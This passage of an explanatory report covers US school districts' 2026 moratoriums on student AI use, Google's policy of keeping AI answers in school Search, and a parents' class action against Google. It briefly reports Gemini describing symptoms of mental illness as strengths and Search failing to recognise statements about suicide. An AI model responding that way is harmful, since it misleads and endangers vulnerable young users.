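| Main reason given | Children need human contact and practice at solving problems themselves | Time to review how students use AI and what safeguards they need | Doubts about whether the district was ready |

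New York City blocked ChatGPT soon after the chatbot appeared, then reversed course. A later draft policy left most decisions about students' AI use to individual teachers, but the district withdrew it after a backlash, according to Tech Policy Press' *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The moratorium came eight days before term began, after months of pressure from parents, teachers and elected officials (PoliticsNY, *AI gets a timeout*, 2026).

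According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), up to 50,000 high school students can join one of five small trials under a teacher's supervision. The tools, none of which is Gemini, are Quill for English, Edia for maths, Brisk Teaching, Playlab and an Intel programme in which students design AI projects. Students use Quill for no more than 15 minutes a week and Edia for no more than 20. High school students must also take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and its risks. The city banned companion chatbots, which offer emotional support, in every grade.

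New York City Public Schools' policy has several exceptions. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* says it doesn't apply to assistive technology that schools are legally required to provide under a disabled student's official support plan. Students with disabilities and those learning English also keep other tools they need, and high school students on career courses can use AI under supervision. Teachers can use AI to plan lessons and do administrative work, but not to grade students, monitor their behaviour or decide whether they move up a grade.

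For everyone else in the younger grades, the ban covers AI in other products as well as chatbots. Klein reported that officials planned to turn off the AI in roughly 38 other products and to drop any product whose AI they couldn't turn off. Amira, the AI reading tutor, was one of the products affected.

New York will have trouble finding out whether the moratorium helped. The city's review of school software currently covers privacy and security but not whether students learn from a product, though the city plans to broaden it. A group of parents, students, educators and union representatives will recommend what to do next in April 2027, before the school year ends. Because the ban covers all the younger grades, the group also won't be able to compare them with similar New York classes that use AI.

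Senior administrators in the Los Angeles Unified School District imposed a moratorium on student AI use on their own authority, citing the spirit of the school board's June vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of it at a committee meeting, according to *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026). Parents who had come to demand a moratorium also learned of it there and changed their speeches to thank the district. Two board members said they were surprised but didn't object to the decision.

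Until then, students aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools after a lesson on responsible use, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive. On district Chromebooks, a web filter called Lightspeed now blocks every site and app it classifies as an AI tool, and a similar filter covers tablets. Dale reported in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the block also applies when a student signs in to a district profile on a personal device. Teachers can still use AI on district devices.

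Google Search was harder to deal with because the AI answer appears on the same page as the links. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, according to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), but a student who has just read the answer to a homework question can't easily ignore it. The district has since reportedly used another company's app to block the summaries (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). Fairfax County, Virginia, has its own filter for AI search results, a much narrower measure than banning all AI.

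Chicago's school district had planned to give high school students the Gemini chatbot in 2026–27. Teachers learned in August that it had dropped the plan. Officials said they had decided in May, after the district's AI committees questioned whether it was ready and teachers at three schools tried the chatbot (Eng (2026), in *CPS scraps Google Gemini plan for high schoolers this year*).

Illinois Families for Public Schools, a campaign group, suggested that it had helped cause the reversal. The group had begun telling parents about the plan only in early August, so if the district's account is right, it could have influenced the announcement but not the decision. Chicago withheld a chatbot from teenagers but kept Amira, an AI reading tutor for younger children that New York was switching off.

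### Other districts

Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026) lists bans by districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI, banning it across all grades* (2026) reports that the Frederick County school board voted 6–1 in October to restrict AI in pre-kindergarten through grade 12, weeks after a Gemini rollout.

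### What teachers and their unions wanted

Teachers were divided. Some joined the campaign for New York's moratorium, and parents and teachers lead Schools Beyond Screens, the Los Angeles group that welcomed the ban. Others, like Chirino, found uses for Gemini that they wanted to keep.

Most teachers may already use AI for their own work. *Flagler AI in Education* (2026) reports that 97.6% of staff who responded to a 2026 survey by Flagler Schools, a Florida district, said they used AI, up from 72.3% in 2024. But even someone who uses AI only to edit one email a month counts as a user, and a teacher who relies on AI for worksheets may still not want a ten-year-old to have it.

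Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* draws attention to how differently schools treat students and teachers. They have good reason to, because a teacher who has AI draft a quiz knows the subject and can correct the mistakes, while a student who has AI answer the quiz misses the practice. But Joyner also worried that teachers who rely on AI could lose creativity and professional judgement.

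Unions have asked for protections as well as limits. Education Week reported in 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to privacy and safety terms that a teachers' union demanded for its classroom product, Claude for Teachers. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, partly blamed students' use of AI for falling PISA scores. A union can consistently want safer AI for teachers and oppose heavy use by students.

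Many teachers also lacked guidance. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland state senator, told News From The States that teachers felt they had to work out how to handle AI "entirely on their own".

### The reasons for the bans, and the replies

New York's main argument was about learning. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and Google makes a similar case for Guided Learning. Neither of Google's classroom trials included children under 13, so New York's caution is easiest to defend for primary schools. The Los Angeles ban also covers 16-year-olds, and there is some evidence that supervised AI can help students of that age.

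Torney reported that Gemini sometimes described symptoms of mental illness as strengths, such as a "superpower". Miami's staff had tested chatbots before choosing one, but the tests Mateo and his colleagues described wouldn't reveal a problem like this, because they used crude provocations, such as asking how to make a bomb.

Mamdani also said families deserved to know that technology companies wouldn't mine their children's data. Utah's education board found that 61% of the educational software it examined shared student data with third parties and 36% shared it with advertisers, according to Scientific American. Those figures explain why parents are suspicious, but they cover school software in general, and Google's promises about Gemini are stronger.

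Chicago and Plymouth gave lack of preparation as their reason. According to *A summer of AI bans in schools* (Merod, 2026), more money and training could fix this, and districts were asking for more resources to introduce AI safely.

Critics also doubted that the bans would work. Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, said generative AI was now built into so many products, including presentation and translation software, that a school could hardly turn it all off. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, called this "a lazy argument". She has a point, because a district that blocks chatbots and essay generators removes the easiest ways to avoid schoolwork, even if it misses a layout tool in PowerPoint. Clancy also thought New York's rules were too weak, because the screen-time limits after grade 2 are only recommendations.

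Janice Jackson of the Aspen Institute told Axios that some educators feared bans would take useful tools from students with special needs or those learning English (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). In *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*, Google's Valle (2025) promoted Gemini's translations and definitions for English learners. New York's exceptions address much of this concern about bans if schools apply them generously.

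The hardest objection to answer is that students will use AI at home without supervision. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, said children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway and children from poorer families would fall behind. In Los Angeles, students with phones can still use any chatbot for homework, but those with only a school Chromebook can't.

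Giving students Gemini at school doesn't stop them from using another chatbot at home. It helps only if supervised lessons change how they use AI unsupervised, which Google's trials in Britain and Sierra Leone didn't measure. New York's high schools will give most of their students 90 minutes of lessons about AI this year, which is very little time to change a habit.

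## Why does Google tie school access to Search to its AI?

Google says AI is now too deeply integrated into Search to remove. It also says that schools asked for more control over its AI and that the new rules give it to them. Critics think Google is using a search engine that schools depend on to get its AI into districts that had just refused it. Google's technical reason looks weak, because some districts already strip the AI answers out of its results pages, but its motives are much harder to establish.

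### The announcement of 3 November

The post by Phillips covers Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search, which will all be off for K-12 student accounts until an administrator turns them on. Phillips wrote that schools should control AI in their classrooms and that Google had listened to schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers. Google also promised more details in the coming months so that schools could prepare, according to the extracts in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026).

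Google's post didn't explicitly say that schools couldn't have Search without AI, as Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) noted in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, so an administrator who read only the post might have seen nothing to object to. That condition came from Phillips, who told reporters at a briefing the day before that a school that simply wants AI off has "the choice to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*. He told the New York Times that students there would see a message from their school saying Search wasn't available.

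Many people took this to mean that a school had to accept the Gemini chatbot to keep Search. On 3 November, Google wrote on X that schools could turn off Gemini and Gemini Notebook and still use Search, but that AI Overviews and AI Mode would stay in Search. LA School Report called this a clarification, while *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy* (Eng, 2026) called it a partial retreat. Google posted it on the day of the announcement, so it seems more likely that Google had explained its policy poorly than that it had changed its plan.

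A school that keeps Gemini off, like Plymouth High in Ohio, can therefore keep Google Search, but only with the AI answers.

Google told the New York Times that it expected the change in early 2027, and LA School Report specified January. Either date would fall in the middle of the one-year moratoriums in New York and Los Angeles.

### What a school can choose

Schools that turn Search on will choose between two versions, neither of which removes AI completely, according to Radar Digital's *Google will block Search in schools that refuse AI* (2026). Google plans to make the version with Guided Learning the default. The table shows what a student would probably get from two kinds of search under each choice.

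| School's choice | A student pastes in a physics problem | A student looks up a country's main exports |
|---|---|---|
| Search with AI Overviews and open chat | A written solution, with AI Mode for follow-up questions | A written answer above the links |
| Search with Guided Learning | Questions and steps towards the solution | Probably a written answer above the links |
| No Google Search | A message that Search isn't available | The same message |

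Students would keep Classroom, Docs and Drive in all three cases, because these aren't among the four products in Google's announcement. Gemini has separate switches, so a school could turn Google Search off and leave the Gemini chatbot on.

A student without Google Search can still open a website by typing its address or clicking a link that a teacher posts in Classroom. The school can also offer another search engine. *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026) advised districts to check the alternatives' AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with school systems. The AI features matter most, because a district that leaves Google over AI Overviews gains little if the replacement also generates AI answers.

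Schools have reasons to want plain links even for simple facts. Eng cited an April New York Times report that found AI Overviews were wrong about 10% of the time. A student who opens two links might notice a mistake and gets some practice judging sources.

### Guided Learning inside Search

The pilot in American schools will use Guided Learning only when Google's systems recognize that a student wants certain kinds of homework help. Google's examples are help with a complex physics problem and with a book report. The student would see prompts to think through the concepts instead of going directly to the answer. Google said it would start with selected schools in late November, collect educators' comments and expand to other districts over the following months. Ortutay and colleagues wrote on 27 November that the feature was not yet available.

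The pilot could make Guided Learning harder to avoid, but only when Google's systems recognize homework. A pasted equation is easy to identify, but "why did the Roman Republic fall" could come from an essay assignment or from a student who has just watched a film. Google could misjudge the question and give a lesson to a student who only wanted an answer, or give the main argument in a paragraph to a student who has an essay to write. Students will probably also learn which wordings lead to guiding questions and which lead to an answer.

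Google presented new evidence with the announcement. Rojas reported that more than 300 University of Tokyo students studied statistics for half a day in a randomized trial. Those with standard online resources improved by 5.3 percentage points on a test, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. Google hadn't published the technical report when it briefed journalists. The 2.8-point difference is encouraging, but the trial tested university students who had set aside half a day to study, so schools can't infer from it how a 12-year-old will react when Search responds to a homework question with another question.

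Guided Learning may fix the homework problem that Common Sense Media found in its July test of Search, but not Search's failures to recognize statements about suicide. Google's description of the pilot includes nothing that would help Search recognize when a student is in distress.

### Could Google separate Search from its AI?

"Search and AI are deeply integrated," Phillips told the New York Times. This could mean that Google uses AI throughout Search, including to interpret queries and rank links. If so, nobody could use Google Search without some AI. But schools want to remove only the written answers and the chat, and there is good evidence that this is possible.

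Users can already turn off the AI response for a single search by adding "-ai" to the query, Eng reported, though Google provides no way to keep AI Overviews off for good. Google offers AI Overviews to under-18s on school accounts only in some countries, so students elsewhere already use Search without them. Fairfax County and Los Angeles have removed the summaries without Google's help.

If Google built a version of Search without AI for schools, it would have to maintain and test it alongside the ordinary one, and might have to explain why adults can't have it. But Google is already building a school version of Search with Guided Learning, which must be harder than leaving out the AI box at the top of the page. Most likely, Google could offer AI-free results and has decided not to.

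Districts' filters are a poor substitute for a setting from Google. They work only on devices the district controls, and they can stop working whenever Google redesigns its results page. If a district had 10,000 students who each searched five times a day, a filter that worked 98% of the time would still let through 1,000 AI answers every day.

When Eng asked why Google won't offer schools AI-free search, Google's representatives referred her to Phillips's post, which doesn't answer the question. A Google representative had given her a reason in 2025, that people found AI Overviews so helpful that they searched more often. That may be true of adults' everyday searches, but it doesn't address the complaint in schools that students find the answers too helpful.

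### Did schools get the control they asked for?

Schools did get part of what they asked for. In August, the Gemini tab appeared in some schools that hadn't requested it. Under the new rules, nothing will appear until an administrator turns it on, so any school that uses Gemini will have chosen to. The default also protects schools whose only technician is on holiday when Google adds a feature.

The new default makes much less difference for Search. Google's guide for families already said that administrators could enable or disable Search, so that choice isn't new. Few schools will want to leave it off, because students use it for research in most subjects. An administrator could turn down Gemini without giving up anything else, but a typical one will turn Search on in January to get the links and will get AI answers too.

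Many parents and teachers wanted Google Search as it worked a few years ago, according to Ortutay and colleagues. Google's statement on X promised "more choice, not less", and the company will offer one more version of Search than before, but it still won't offer the older version that prompted many of the requests for control.

### Is a dominant supplier overriding local decisions?

New York's moratorium shows how Google's rule could conflict with a district's own. If officials there stick to their plan to drop any product whose AI they can't turn off, students up to grade 8 will lose Google Search. The city could install a filter instead, as Los Angeles did, but it would then rely on a workaround to carry out a policy that its mayor and schools chancellor had announced.

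Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access to Google’s* that Mayor Mamdani accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Lina Khan, who used to lead the Federal Trade Commission, also accused Google of using its monopoly to coerce schools, and Senator Bernie Sanders called the policy "extortion".

These accusations draw on an idea from competition law called *tying*, which means making customers who want one product take another as well. Tying can be illegal if the seller has so much power over the first product that customers have little real choice. The most important questions here are whether AI answers are a separate product or part of a modern search engine, and how easily schools can switch to another provider. The word "integrated" is useful to Google partly because it implies that AI answers are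 part of Search.

Some of Google's critics have weakened their own case on the second question. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer of the Los Angeles district, told a school board committee that the district could change its default search engine "literally overnight". If that is right, Google has less power over schools through Search than Mamdani and Khan suggest. The November policy doesn't threaten to take away Chromebooks or Classroom, which would be far harder to replace because a district would have to buy new machines, move years of schoolwork and retrain teachers.

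The policy still harms schools, even though they could switch to another search engine. Students and teachers know Google, and a district would have to spend time testing a replacement in the middle of a school year because of a decision it had no part in. Google is entitled to decide what it sells, but describing the result as control for schools is harder to defend.

### Guesses about Google's motives

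Google's reasons did not convince everyone, so NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026) examined the company's motives. People outside Google can only speculate about them. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg he was "guessing" that Google wanted to force people to use AI for business reasons. Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, thought Google was streamlining its products, "surely reducing internal costs".

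Bowen's guess fits the known facts a little better. Google doesn't let adults turn AI Overviews off permanently either, which suggests that it wants one version of Search for everybody, including schools. Horvath's explanation could also be true, since a company that wants more people to use its AI would have reason to refuse both adults and schools.

Other critics point to a Google presentation from November 2020 about winning young customers. "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life," it read. A Google spokesperson said the documents mischaracterized the company's work. The presentation is evidence that people at Google saw schools as a source of future customers. But it predates ChatGPT by two years, so it can't show why Google made a decision about AI in 2026.

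Merod reported that Kelly Gonez, a Los Angeles school board member, thought the timing was "not coincidental" because Google acted after the two largest districts had restricted AI. Google also links its decision to what schools had told it in recent months. The timing is equally consistent with Google trying to satisfy worried districts and with Google trying to overrule them.

If the aim was to protect Google's position in schools, the policy could backfire. Education made up 60% of the $14 billion global Chromebook market in 2025, according to figures in Rogelberg's article, so Google has a lot to lose if districts start to see it as an unreliable supplier. The policy could also lead districts to look for another search engine, which few had much reason to do before November.

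### Los Angeles takes out the summaries

Los Angeles made the largest practical response, without announcing it. Several members of Schools Beyond Screens, the parents' group that had welcomed the district's moratorium, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee on Friday 13 November, where Gonez accused Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage". By Monday, AI Overviews had disappeared from Google Search on district devices. Bridie Lee, one of the leaders of the parents' group, told Ortutay and colleagues that the change was "the talk of the playground".

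The group asked parents for videos of their children's laptop screens to verify the change, and the district then confirmed it. Officials said they had temporarily suspended the summaries to keep students' experience "age-appropriate and safe". Only a weekend separated the meeting from the change, so the parents may have prompted it, but the district could also have been preparing the filter already.

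The district had turned off AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year. Now that the summaries are gone too, students there have roughly what Google says it can't provide, a version of Search without AI. Teachers and other staff still have the AI functions.

### Chicago prepares to do without Google

On 9 November, Chicago school officials told Eng they hadn't decided how to respond to the new Search policy. The district has since begun blocking generative AI tools on student accounts despite the threat to Search, according to CBS News' *Chicago Public Schools blocks generative AI on student account as Google threatens*. Its students will probably lose Google Search in 2027 unless Google changes its rule or the district relies on a filter.

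Local politics may push Chicago further. At least 11 people who had just won school board seats had signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. The pledge cites a 2026 report in which the Brookings Institution, a research organization, concluded that the current risks of using generative AI in children's education outweigh the benefits. Karen Zaccor, a re-elected board member, is working with parents' groups on a resolution about AI, screen time and privacy.

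The city was also one of the sites of a national day of protest on 11 November against "Big Tech bullies in our schools". A photograph in Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) shows students, teachers and parents gathered across the street from a Google office. Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools, which helped organize the protest, told Eng it was "fundamentally problematic" for a for-profit company to dictate how technology works in schools.

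### Criticism from Google's staff and from Congress

Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition in November asking the company to let schools turn off AI and keep Search. They were partly worried about Google's reputation, writing that press reports made it look as if it were "punishing schools for not using AI", but they also argued that it should respect its users and listen to their concerns about its products. The signers were a small share of Google's workforce and may not know how Search works, but the petition shows that the policy had critics with no obvious interest in harming the company.

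House Democrats including Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. They argued that Google was using its dominance in search to get ahead of other companies that sell AI tutoring. They also said Google was treating students "as guinea pigs", since it was still refining Guided Learning.

The competition argument deserves attention because a small company that sells a maths tutor has to persuade each district to try it, while Google can put its own tutor in front of every student who searches for help with an equation. But the lawmakers went too far in accusing Google of forcing Guided Learning into Classroom. The Classroom version goes only to schools that have enabled Gemini, and a school can refuse Gemini without losing Search. The lawmakers' complaint about Search is much stronger. A letter from members of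 Congress doesn't oblige either agency to open a case.

### The parents' class action

Eight parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and DeepMind Technologies on 1 December 2026 in the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, in Marshall. The parents want to represent American students and their families in a class action, a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of a much larger group. The lawsuit challenges Google's AI in schools as a whole, while the North Carolina lawsuit concerns one girl's conversations with the AI.

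The parents allege that Google "knowingly marketed and distributed defective products to schools", according to KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI*. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from one of the four legal organizations behind the case, sets out the other main claims:

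- Google put too many ways to reach its AI into its education products, and these have caused students physical, psychological, economic and privacy harm.
- Google ignored warnings about safety because it was racing OpenAI to release new models.
- Google used its monopoly position in education to coerce schools into using its AI, most recently with the Search policy.

They want the court to declare that Google acted unlawfully and to issue an injunction ordering Google to remove Gemini from its education products, but they aren't asking for money.

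One of the parents, from Berkeley, California, told KQED that teachers have to "play Whack-a-Mole" whenever Google turns on another AI feature on school Chromebooks. The parent also complained that children who should be learning from their mistakes get "a nearly omniscient tool that does their work for them". The first complaint is easier to prove because Google's release notices show when each feature arrived. To prove the second, the parents would have to show that the tools harmed students' learning, and trials so far have had mixed results, depending on the chatbot's design and who supervises the students.

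The parents are also asking for much more than Los Angeles or Chicago wanted. If they won the full order, Miami-Dade would lose the chatbot it spent months choosing, and Utah's districts could no longer decide whether to use Gemini. The order would then override local decisions, which is what critics accuse Google of doing. An order to offer schools Search without AI would address the complaint about coercion and let those districts keep their choices.

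Google said it would review the claims. In a statement to ABC News (*Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools*, 2026), it said it builds its tools to support learning in class, "not maximize screen time or engagement". It also said it gives schools control over classroom technology, including ways to manage access, set digital curfews and reduce distractions. None of the controls it mentioned lets a school remove the AI answers from Search while keeping the links.

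### Where the plan stood in early December

Google hadn't withdrawn the policy by 3 December, when KQED reported on the lawsuit. The only known change was the 3 November statement that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search. The change was perhaps a month away, and Google still hadn't given schools an exact date or the details it had promised.

The lawsuit is unlikely to resolve the matter before then. Google can first ask the court to dismiss the case, and a judge has to decide whether the parents can represent a class. The parents could request a temporary order delaying the change, but they would have to persuade the judge that waiting for a full trial would cause serious harm.

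Districts with restrictions on AI therefore have to make their own plans. Turning Search on and filtering out the AI, as Los Angeles does now, would disrupt lessons least, if the filters still work after Google changes its settings. A district could test this before January by running the filter on one school's laptops and having staff try a few hundred typical homework searches. It could also try the same searches on another search engine, to have a replacement ready if the filter fails.
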